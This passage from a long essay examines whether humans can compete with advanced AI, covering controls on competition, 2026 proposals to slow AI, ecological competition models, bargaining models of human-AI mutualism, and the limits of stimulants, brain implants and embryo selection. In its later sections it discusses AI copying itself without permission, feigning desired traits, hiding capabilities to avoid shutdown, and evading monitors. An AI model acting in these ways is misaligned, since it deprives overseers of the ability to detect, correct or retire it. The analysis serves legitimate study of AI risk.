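Society would have to prevent such rivals from arising or keep them from becoming powerful. It might prohibit people from creating agents with certain values, or limit reproduction, technological progress, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

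A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested a narrower rule that would tolerate all values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed this would help if few other values had a competitive advantage, but said people would still have to examine other possible cases, such as rivals willing to use cruelty. It could also be hard to tell who had broken the rule, since an ordinary company could become more like a locust over several decades without ever deciding to.

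Real races usually include both reluctant and eager competitors. Most shopkeepers might vote to close on Sundays, for example, while a few would gladly open. If the eager ones are rare, a majority can restrain them with ordinary laws and penalties. Bostrom's long-run argument calls for more than that, because if uploads can copy themselves freely, a few eager ones outside the law's reach could soon outnumber everyone inside it.

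### The dangers of control

An authority strong enough to control evolution could do terrible things. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no better-run country to tempt them to reform, and the state could stagnate "without falling behind".

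Stagnation is possible even without tyranny. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which do worse work than their competitors would and keep those competitors out. Assadi notes Hanson's worry that a world government would slowly rot, as companies and legal systems often seem to, with no rival to replace it.

People who argue for more control also tend to imagine their favourite version of it. Someone who campaigns for a wise council of scientists may get a council of generals. Carlsmith thinks anyone deciding whether to constrain competition should compare the likely result of trying with how bad unrestrained competition would be. Even a world of locusts might not be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective mind is.

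Bostrom partly answers the fear of stagnation. He argues that a singleton would not need to forbid experiments in advance, because it could step in later if one threatened its basic laws. It could also be a small institution with a narrow purpose. His reply helps less with tyranny, because his remedy depends on the singleton having no outside rivals, and rulers without rivals can expand a narrow purpose.

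Assadi suggests that coordination among independent powers may be more promising than a world government. If one member of an alliance became tyrannical, the others might still resist it. But an alliance is easier to leave, so it would protect people's values less reliably.

Carlsmith points out that similar questions about control arise for other reasons. For example, if a future technology allowed a small group to destroy the world, people might want some authority to keep it out of the wrong hands. He concludes that the best futures would probably need much restraint on competition, at least against locusts, and that people should face the dangers of that restraint honestly. Assadi is more doubtful that anyone can do much to restrain competition. If it has shaped history more than leaders have, leaders who try to stop it now may have little success.

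These dangers are greatest for permanent control over how everyone lives. A ten-year limit on training the largest AI systems would need inspectors and penalties, but it wouldn't require anyone to supervise future evolution.

### Restraining AI, enhancement or both

If governments halted the development of advanced AI, nobody would need an implant to keep up with it. Violations would be fairly easy to spot, because developing the most advanced systems takes enormous amounts of computing power. But people would still compete with each other, and a lawyer might still feel she had to take stimulants because a colleague did.

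Limiting enhancement would ease the pressure on people to compete with each other, but it would not slow AI. People would have to hope that AI systems worked on their behalf, or at least respected their property. Regulators would also struggle to distinguish enhancement from treatment, and doping bans in sport show how hard such rules can be to enforce.

Restraining both AI and enhancement would protect people's values from more kinds of competition, but it would need the most control, because inspectors would have to watch clinics as well as data centres. It would also be the closest of the three options to Bostrom's fossilized world, and people would give up whatever help enhancement might offer in making AI safe.

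In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend halting AI research while people develop ways to make themselves smarter. They compare trying to keep up with AI through augmentation to using 1908 technology to build a cyborg horse that could keep up with a Model T Ford. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but engineers would build fast cars long before fast horses, even if they started on the horses twenty years earlier.

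They also see little benefit in sending information straight into the brain, since screens already deliver it quite well through the eyes. To teach someone a skill, an implant would have to connect in the right way with the person's existing thoughts and beliefs, and scientists are far from knowing how to do that. Without a halt, partial progress could even be harmful, because AI researchers might use half-understood discoveries about the brain before biologists had finished the work.

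Under this plan, smarter people would use the time to look for a way out of the danger. Enhancement would then threaten human values less than it does in the four-step dilemma, because solving a hard problem, unlike outproducing a rival, depends more on good judgement than on a willingness to go without sleep.

But rivals might see a country's augmented scientists as a threat, because those scientists could also design better weapons. Other countries would then want augmented scientists of their own, and the race to build AI would become a race to augment people. The halt would also have to last as long as the augmentation took, which could be decades if it started with embryos.

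### Where proposals to slow AI stand in late 2026

Current proposals deal with AI and mostly leave human enhancement alone. They range from preparing to slow down to banning superintelligence permanently.

On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, they warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would let the world "pace" AI, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). The racing models support this approach for firms that want to slow down but don't trust one another.

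Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with a bill that would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

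At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Independent audits might make the companies' promises more believable, but breaking those promises would not be illegal.

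An international agreement looks further off. In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. A year later, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted something more practical. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

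A treaty that left out the United States or China would run into Bostrom's problem of a country restraining itself alone. Brookings (2026) described a widening divide between the two countries at the summer's AI summits. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the arms-race view of AI, quotes the passage.

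The public may be readier for restraint than governments are. The same essay cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that calls for a halt grew again in late November after the head of Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving. One congresswoman asked how many more of the industry's own engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry.

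## Do humans and AI compete for the same niche?

Many arguments about competing with AI borrow from biology. Sotala compares people to a shrinking strand of RNA, and Bostrom describes tireless workers who displace everyone else by natural selection. If the Red Queen effect applies to people and AI, people will have to keep enhancing themselves just to keep up. The weaker side could disappear if competitive exclusion applies. But these two ideas may not apply, because biologists developed them by studying organisms that don't own property, obey laws or design their own competitors.

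### Running to stay in the same place

The biologist Leigh Van Valen set out to show that groups of organisms become more likely to die out as they get older. He found that they don't, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis*. As Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* recounts, his 1973 paper drew on the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms. For each broad kind, he plotted the number of groups that reached each age on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that the same fraction of the survivors dies out in every million years:

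N(t) = N₀ × e^(−δt)

Here N₀ is the number of groups at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and δ is the risk of extinction per million years. If δ is 0.1, about half the groups are gone after 7 million years and half of the rest after another 7. A group that has already lasted 50 million years is no safer than one that has just appeared.

The risk did vary between kinds of organism. Early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones. But in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen restated the main finding for nearly all the groups he had data on, provided their members were ecologically similar.

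This is puzzling, because natural selection ought to make a long-lived group better at surviving. Van Valen argued that a species mostly has to cope with other species, which are improving too. When one does better, its neighbours do worse, and on average the gains and losses cancel out. He named the idea after the Red Queen, the Lewis Carroll character who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) quotes his remark that the Red Queen "does not need changes in the physical environment".

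Researchers have since challenged both the finding and the explanation. In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues studied 145 million years of fossils and found that young species were more likely to die out, especially those less than 4 million years old. They cite the same pattern in mammalian carnivores but the opposite in trilobites, whose older groups were at greater risk.

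*Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) challenges the explanation more broadly. Vermeij and Roopnarine point out that fossil species often stay much the same for millions of years, which is hard to reconcile with constant adaptation. They also argue that organisms seldom drive each other to extinction, except on islands and in lakes. A new competitor usually pushes its victims into refuges where it can't follow, such as deep water or mountain forest. The resources that species compete for have also grown. The phosphate in seawater, which limits how much can live there, rose nearly sevenfold over the past half-billion years, so competitors could all do better at once.

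Vermeij and Roopnarine also used a simple game to work through every way three species could push one another to change. Of the 64 patterns, only three kept all the species changing in one direction for ever, and 53 left them all where they had started or going back and forth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting the patterns this way assumes they are equally common in nature. They also describe an experiment that did fit the Red Queen, in which worms exposed to harmful bacteria evolved to reproduce sexually more often while the bacteria became more infectious.

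Vermeij and Roopnarine make one large exception to their rule, for humans. Technology has let humans wipe out other species on a scale that no ordinary competitor has matched. AI may have more in common with humans in this respect than with an invading snail, so the refuges may not offer people much comfort.

The Red Queen effect is best treated as limited to contests where rivals keep responding to each other and compete for a prize that doesn't grow. It applies to candidates for a single promotion, but not to doctors in a country that is short of them, because one doctor's use of stimulants needn't put another out of work. Even where the effect applies, it implies only that people would have to keep improving to hold their place, not which values they would lose along the way. It also describes rivals that improve at roughly the same pace, so if AI improved much faster than people could,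 people would fall behind however hard they tried.

### Complete competitors

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in tubes with a steady supply of bacteria to eat. Each species did well alone. When he put *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* together, both multiplied at first, but *P. caudatum* eventually died out. Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with a different species, *Paramecium bursaria*, and both survived. One fed mainly on bacteria floating in the tube and the other on yeast at the bottom.

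The ecologist Garrett Hardin summed up the principle in 1960 as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He reasoned that no two populations are exactly equal, and that even a tiny advantage compounds. If the food supply can support only a fixed total, the population that grows more slowly must eventually die out.

Hardin accepted that observation could never refute this. If two species keep living together, an ecologist can always say their niches must differ in some way nobody has noticed.

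A year later, G. Evelyn Hutchinson described an apparent exception. Dozens of species of plankton may live in the same lake, all needing light and the same few nutrients, in water that the wind keeps mixing. One species should have eliminated the others. Hutchinson suggested that the seasons change the conditions before any species can do so. Economies change too, but this would help people only if some of the changes favoured them.

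In modern coexistence theory, which draws heavily on the work of the ecologist Peter Chesson, the outcome of competition depends on how much two niches overlap and how big an advantage one competitor has over the other, rather than on whether the niches are identical. A species survives in the long run if it can recover whenever it becomes rare. The more it differs from its rival, the bigger the disadvantage it can withstand.

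Competitive exclusion therefore doesn't imply that the strong always eliminate the weak, and it gives no indication of how long the loser has.

### An example with people and machines

The standard equations for two competing populations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, show how different two competitors have to be. Let H and M be the amounts of human and machine activity that an economy supports:

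dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + aM)/K_H)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + bH)/K_M)

K_H and K_M are the capacities, or the sizes that each population would reach with no competitor. The overlap is measured by a, the room that each machine unit takes from humans, and b, the room that each human unit takes from machines. The growth rates r_H and r_M apply when there is plenty of room. Both populations survive if

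a < K_H/K_M and b < K_M/K_H

These conditions don't include growth rates. A machine population that copied itself faster would reach its final size sooner, but that size would be the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human capacity is 100 and machine capacity is 1,000. Each machine unit costs humans 0.05 units, perhaps because data centres push up the price of electricity, and each human unit costs machines 0.5 units. The limit on a is 100/1,000, or 0.1, so humans survive. They settle at

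H = (K_H − aK_M)/(1 − ab) = (100 − 50)/(1 − 0.025) ≈ 51

and machines settle at about 974. Humans have roughly half of what they would have had alone. They are much the weaker competitor, and they survive because the machines mostly live on other things.

Now people enhance themselves, and their capacity doubles to 200. But enhanced people do more of the same work as the machines and need more of the same chips and electricity, so a rises to 0.3. The limit also rises, but only to 0.2. At full size, the machines take up 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 units of room, and humans have only 200. The human population shrinks to nothing, though each person is more capable than before, because the increased overlap with the machines outweighs the gain in capacity.

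The result depends on how much overlap comes with the enhancement.

| | Human capacity | Overlap (a) | Limit on a | Humans settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 51 |
| Enhancement, no extra overlap | 200 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 154 |
| Enhancement, some extra overlap | 200 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 54 |
| Enhancement, much more overlap | 200 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

A drug that kept people healthy into old age might belong in the second row, because it wouldn't make them need anything that machines need. Uploads would be closer to the last row, since they would need computing power and electricity, as AI does.

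Chesson's approach shows why the extra capacity didn't save people. The overall overlap between the two populations is √(ab), and people can withstand a competitive advantage of up to 1/√(ab). Enhancement lowers this limit from 6.3 to 2.6. The machines' actual advantage, (K_M/K_H) × √(a/b), rises from 3.2 to 3.9, which is now above the limit. Doubling human capacity alone would have halved the machines' advantage, but the extra overlap more than reversed that gain.

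Unenhanced people would also die out if machine capacity grew to 2,000, because the limit for them would fall to 0.05. People who had enhanced without adding to the overlap would last until machine capacity reached 4,000. The example is therefore a reason to ask what an enhancement would make people depend on, rather than a reason to reject all enhancement.

### Where people differ from pond life

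Van Valen warned in *Some aspects of mathematical ecology* that the ordinary use of such mathematics can give nonsense as well as insight. The example would be nonsense as a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure these quantities for people and AI, and the equations leave out most of what distinguishes an economy from an ecosystem.

People can lose their niche at work and still have a living, provided that the law protects what they own, as Hanson hopes it will. Unlike a paramecium, which eats only what it can catch, a retired landlord can live on the rent from her flat even if a machine could do everything she does better.

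Humans and AI can also form alliances, which Gause's two species couldn't. A lawyer with an AI assistant competes against other lawyers with AI assistants, so each competing firm includes both humans and AI.

People can also change the overlap. A government could require data centres to build their own power stations, well away from farmland. If that reduced each machine unit's effect on people from 0.05 to 0.02, the unenhanced population in the example would settle at about 81 instead of 51.

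The equations also assume that both populations expand whenever they have room. Animals generally do, but a chess program doesn't try to acquire more computers after winning a game, because nobody designed it to. People disagree about whether future AI systems will try to expand.

### Domesticated machines

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could give the most influential AIs selfish tendencies. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some spread more than others, and that their traits pass to their successors. AI systems meet all three conditions. Competing companies and governments will adopt whichever systems work best, and Hendrycks expects these to be deceptive and power-seeking. AIs altruistic towards people would be less fit and so become rarer.

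In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich replied that it matters who does the selecting. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people. Such breeding meets Hendrycks's three conditions but produces the opposite of a selfish animal. A species is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI was still domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided which systems to build, release and retire.

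They don't think commercial competition has to change this. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it can go wrong in many more ways and its engineers understand it poorly. But people can shape things they don't understand, as farmers did when they bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was.

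Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. AI could also "go feral" by copying itself without permission and competing for money and computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous, but add that a superintelligent AI might prefer to plan its own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection.

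A clever AI might also work out which traits its breeders wanted and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that was already selfish would do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to an argument about evolution, but selfish behaviour could have another source. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry quotes this line in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and objects that the argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related.

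Even if Boudry is right and AI remains obedient, people could still lose their niche, just as horses lost their work to tractors, which have no goals of their own. The system an employer finds most useful may be one that does the staff's work for less money. Selection by humans could therefore increase the overlap between people and machines.

An AI can please its users without being good for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* warns that submissive systems may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and so make them more extreme.

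### How long AI would need people

Species can also help each other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni uses a bargaining model to test the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other.

The two sides divide one unit of resources, and θ, the AI's independence, is the fraction of its output that it could manage without human help. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to get that help, which is also the most that competition between AIs can win for people. People will be better off than they were before AI only if they need less than that. In general, an exchange can benefit both sides only if

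θ < 1 − max(x_h, x̄)

Here x_h is the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI, and x̄ is the share needed to keep human workers and institutions going.

AI can make x_h smaller by helping people do more with the resources they have. In Mohseni's calculations, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1. If resources become ten times as productive, people can reach their earlier welfare with a tenth of them, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. The limit on θ is then 0.9, provided that sustaining human work takes no more than a tenth of resources. If resources become only three times as productive, the limit is about 0.67.

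This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but it could also produce ten times as much alone. Comparative advantage implies only that people's help is worth something, which may be less than they need.

Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee people a good deal. Suppose it takes only 5 per cent of resources to keep people working, and a breakdown in bargaining would cost them half of what they had before AI. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer them just the 5 per cent. With s at 10, they would have about 62 per cent of their old welfare, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of numbers and found a deal good for both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 37 per cent. These percentages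 depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

People might have a second kind of leverage if they could damage an AI that treated them badly, for instance by cutting off its electricity. The strength of this threat depends on the size of the damage relative to the AI's output. If the output grows and the damage people can do doesn't, the threat gradually weakens.

### When AI no longer needs anyone

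Once people have nothing to trade and nothing to threaten, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this by α, the weight that the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, people stay above their old standard of living only if

α > κ/(κ + u′)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and u′ is how much people would gain from slightly more than x_h. With s at 10, u′ is about 3.7. An AI with a κ of 10 must then have an α above 0.73, and one with a κ of 1,000 must have an α above 0.996. The exact figures depend on the units for output and welfare. The trend towards perfect alignment depends on a more important assumption, which is that the AI's appetite for resources is insatiable.

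AIs that don't care about people might displace even well-aligned ones. Mohseni assumes that AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so caring AIs are at a disadvantage if they leave, say, 10 per cent of their resources to people while uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch an uncaring AI half the time and confiscate 30 per cent of its resources when they do, it loses 15 per cent on average. That is more than the caring AIs give away, so uncaring AIs die out. But if monitors catch it only a quarter of the time, it loses 7.5 per cent on average, and uncaring AIs displace the caring ones.

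Developers impose this kind of penalty when they retire a badly behaved system, so domestication can work in Mohseni's model as long as people can tell which systems to retire. That may be difficult, because if people would shut down any AI that proved very capable, even a well-meaning one would have a reason to hide its abilities. People could ask other AIs to do the monitoring, but this creates a tipping point. With the same numbers, and monitors that initially catch half the offenders, uncaring AIs win once they exceed a third of the population, because too few honest monitors remain.

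One objection is that, with growth, supporting people will take few resources. Mohseni agrees, but replies that an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to give up even a tiny amount. Growth does reduce how much the AI would have to care. If resources in human hands became more productive as fast as the AI did, the α that people needed would stop rising, staying at about 0.73 in the example. The objection is therefore a good one if AI's demand for resources turns out to be limited, or if people's needs shrink as quickly as AI's uses for resources multiply. But better technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

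An AI that didn't need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than they were before AI. They would lose only the benefits of the partnership. But an AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Whether an indifferent AI hurts people therefore depends on how much its needs overlap with theirs, as in the ecological example. If it used only resources that people had no use for, they would still have what they need to live.

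Biology offers examples of very unequal partners that stay together. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells, and most of their genes have since moved to the host. The host keeps them because it still needs them. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done.

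### Enhanced people in the same model

Mohseni doesn't consider enhancement, so applying the model to it is an inference. An enhancement that helped people do more with the same resources would reduce the share they needed and let them benefit from exchange with a more independent AI. An enhancement that took many resources to maintain would do the opposite. If enhanced workers needed so much computing power that sustaining human work took a quarter of all resources, the limit on θ would fall from 0.9 to 0.75.

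Enhancement might also make AI more dependent on people, but only if it let them supply something AI couldn't produce itself. For example, a surgeon might be worth paying if an implant let her judge a patient's wishes better than any machine could, but she would add very little if it only let her do arithmetic nearly as fast as a machine.

The surgeon would also need to be hard to replace with another human. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The surgeon's implant might make her rich while she was the only one who had it, but if every surgeon bought one, the AI could hire whichever asked for least.

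## How fast can people be improved, compared with AI?

An implant could make a surgeon more valuable to AI only if she got it while AI still needed surgeons. So how long an enhancement takes to arrive matters as well as how much it helps.

Many of the most impressive results come from patients. A device that lets a paralysed man talk at half the normal speed can transform his life, but it would slow down anyone who can already speak. Engineers may learn things from it that later help them enhance people, but it isn't evidence that they can do so yet.

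### Stimulant drugs

Many healthy people already take stimulants. Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine raise the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, brain chemicals involved in motivation and attention. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe to people who can't stay awake, has more complicated effects that researchers understand less well.

Cognitive-enhancing drugs have small benefits for rested, healthy adults. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. The largest improvement was in recall on methylphenidate, at 0.43. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive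 Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 single-dose trials and also found a very small effect, of 0.10.

Some older figures are much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites an analysis by Repantis and colleagues that found an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate. But *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes their work as finding some effect on memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's thinking). *Pills or Push-Ups?* itself concludes that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

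Most of these studies used simple tests. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a task closer to demanding work, the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses items to put in a bag to get the highest total value without going over a weight limit. For example, if the bag holds 10 kilograms, two 5-kilogram items worth $45 each give a total of $90. A 6-kilogram item worth $60 has more value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. A dozen items can be combined in about 4,000 ways, so it helps to be systematic.

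Each participant tried the task on four days, at least a week apart, after taking one of the three drugs or a placebo. The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate they took around 50 per cent longer, according to Good Morning America's *'Smart' drugs may backfire when used as cognitive enhancers, study finds*, and spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. But each move added less value, and the finished bags were worth slightly less. People found the perfect answer about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. Bowman and colleagues found that people on the drugs began more randomly, so the first full bag they tried had less in common with the best one.

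People who were unusually productive on the placebo also tended to fall below average on the drugs, while some weaker performers improved. That is discouraging for anyone hoping stimulants will help the best human experts keep up with AI. The trial tested single doses, though, and regular users might respond differently.

Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, found a similar pattern in 39 players. On methylphenidate or modafinil, the players thought for longer and lost more games on time. They did better than on a placebo only when the researchers excluded those games.

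Stimulants do help tired people stay awake, an effect that the studies of rested adults don't measure. A lawyer who takes them to work through the night may bill more hours without thinking any better. Progress has also been slow. Doctors have prescribed methylphenidate since the 1950s and modafinil since the 1990s, and a new drug usually takes a decade or more to reach patients.

### Brain-computer interfaces

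A BCI that restores communication usually reads signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one that lets people type by trying to move their fingers. Each letter on an on-screen keyboard corresponds to moving a finger up, down or into a curl. Electrodes detect the attempt, software turns it into a letter, and a language model corrects the text. The faster of the two participants reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares this with the speed of texting.

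Other implants decode attempts to speak. Without one, Casey Harrell, who has ALS, could correctly convey only about six words a minute, according to Science News Explores' *A man silenced by paralysis got his ‘voice’ back, thanks to AI*. Researchers gave him an implant with 256 electrodes (UC Davis Health, 2026), and he now averages 56 words a minute. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years. For the first 280 days, researchers visited his home two to four times a week to set it up, then taught his caregivers to do it. He rated 79 per cent of his sentences as correct or mostly correct, and fixed another 13 per cent himself.

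| How the person communicates | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements (Brown University, 2026) | 22 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink, 2026) | 40 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home (UC Davis, 2026) | 56 |
| Ordinary typing | about 50 |
| Ordinary speech | 120 to 150 |

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says that Neuralink wants to reach 140 words a minute through a new trial.

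The top speed for speech hasn't risen since 2023. That August, Brown University (2023) announced 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record, and a team in San Francisco reported 78 with another patient. Accuracy has improved far more. The system that reached 62 words a minute got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Harrell's system, with a similar vocabulary, was more than 99 per cent accurate in structured tests, according to Nature Asia.

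New devices keep arriving. In September, Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had talked to her grandchildren by phone. In November, a Shanghai team described a woman with ALS who has one implant for speech and a second that picks up the tones of Mandarin. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) gives her speed as about 80 characters a minute when she tries to speak aloud and 110 when she speaks silently, with somewhat more errors. (A Chinese character stands for a whole syllable, so this is much faster than typing 110 letters.)

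All of this restores lost function. The closest thing to an enhancement is cursor control, which developers test by asking people to click on squares in a grid. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click conveys nearly 10 bits, so someone who hits one a second scores almost 10 bits per second. Neuralink's first user had reached 4.61 bits per second by March 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. By January 2026, several users had passed the 8 to 10 that Tesla North gives for able-bodied people with a mouse. This progress is fast, but it only lets a few people point and click slightly faster than most people can.

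Erler and Müller suggest that such an implant may count as a "therapeutic enhancement", because healthy people can't control a machine by thought. But this new ability would help someone compete only if it let them do better work, and no trial has yet shown that an implant does this for a healthy person. Some companies sell headsets that record brain activity through the scalp and are meant to improve attention. Erler and Müller note that critics have questioned how reliable the headsets' measurements are.

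The brain may limit how fast people can think and act. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people do both at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving puzzles, although their senses take in around a billion. They predict that a brain implant would run at the same 10 bits per second. If they are right, replacing the slow link between brain and computer, as Musk wants to do, would not make people faster.

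Developers can improve a BCI's software in months, and participants in the typing study calibrated their BCIs with as few as 30 sentences. Better electrodes take years to develop, and users need another operation to get them.

### Choosing and editing embryos

Embryo selection takes place during IVF. A clinic reads the DNA of several embryos and gives each one a score based on many genetic variants that are associated with, say, performance in intelligence tests. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

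gain ≈ E × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here E is how far the best embryo is likely to be above the average of the group, in standard deviations, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score predicts, and the formula halves it because siblings differ less than strangers do. The gain is about 2.6 points if R² is 2.5 per cent and about 5.2 points if it is 10 per cent, so a score that predicts four times as much only doubles the gain.

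*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. In 2024, the Guardian reported that a US company, Heliospect, was offering customers a gain of more than six. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated that if scientists understood the genetics far better, selecting the best of ten could add about 11.5 points and the best of a hundred 18.8, but few couples can produce that many embryos.

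These gains are predictions. Nobody has yet measured one in an adult whose parents chose them for their score, and a baby conceived this month won't turn 21 until 2048.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a way to shorten the wait. If scientists could turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed several generations in a laboratory and accumulate the gains before anyone was born. No one can do this with human cells yet, and any resulting child would still have to grow up.

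Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so parents wouldn't be limited to the variants their embryos already have. But each variant has a very small effect. Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 1.1 million people and found more than a thousand variants associated with time spent in education, each typically linked to an extra 1.7 weeks of schooling. Even if all of these variants caused the extra schooling, which is doubtful, an editor would have to make about 30 changes to add a year. Every change risks damaging other DNA, and the child would live with any mistake.

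Editing an adult's genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the new genes would have to reach billions of cells in a brain that had already developed.

### Copying a brain

No one has been uploaded, so uploading has not improved anyone. Mapping a fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, took hundreds of scientists six years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

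A map wouldn't be enough, either. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't run a copy that does everything the worm does. They would also need to know how strong each connection is and how it changes as the worm learns.

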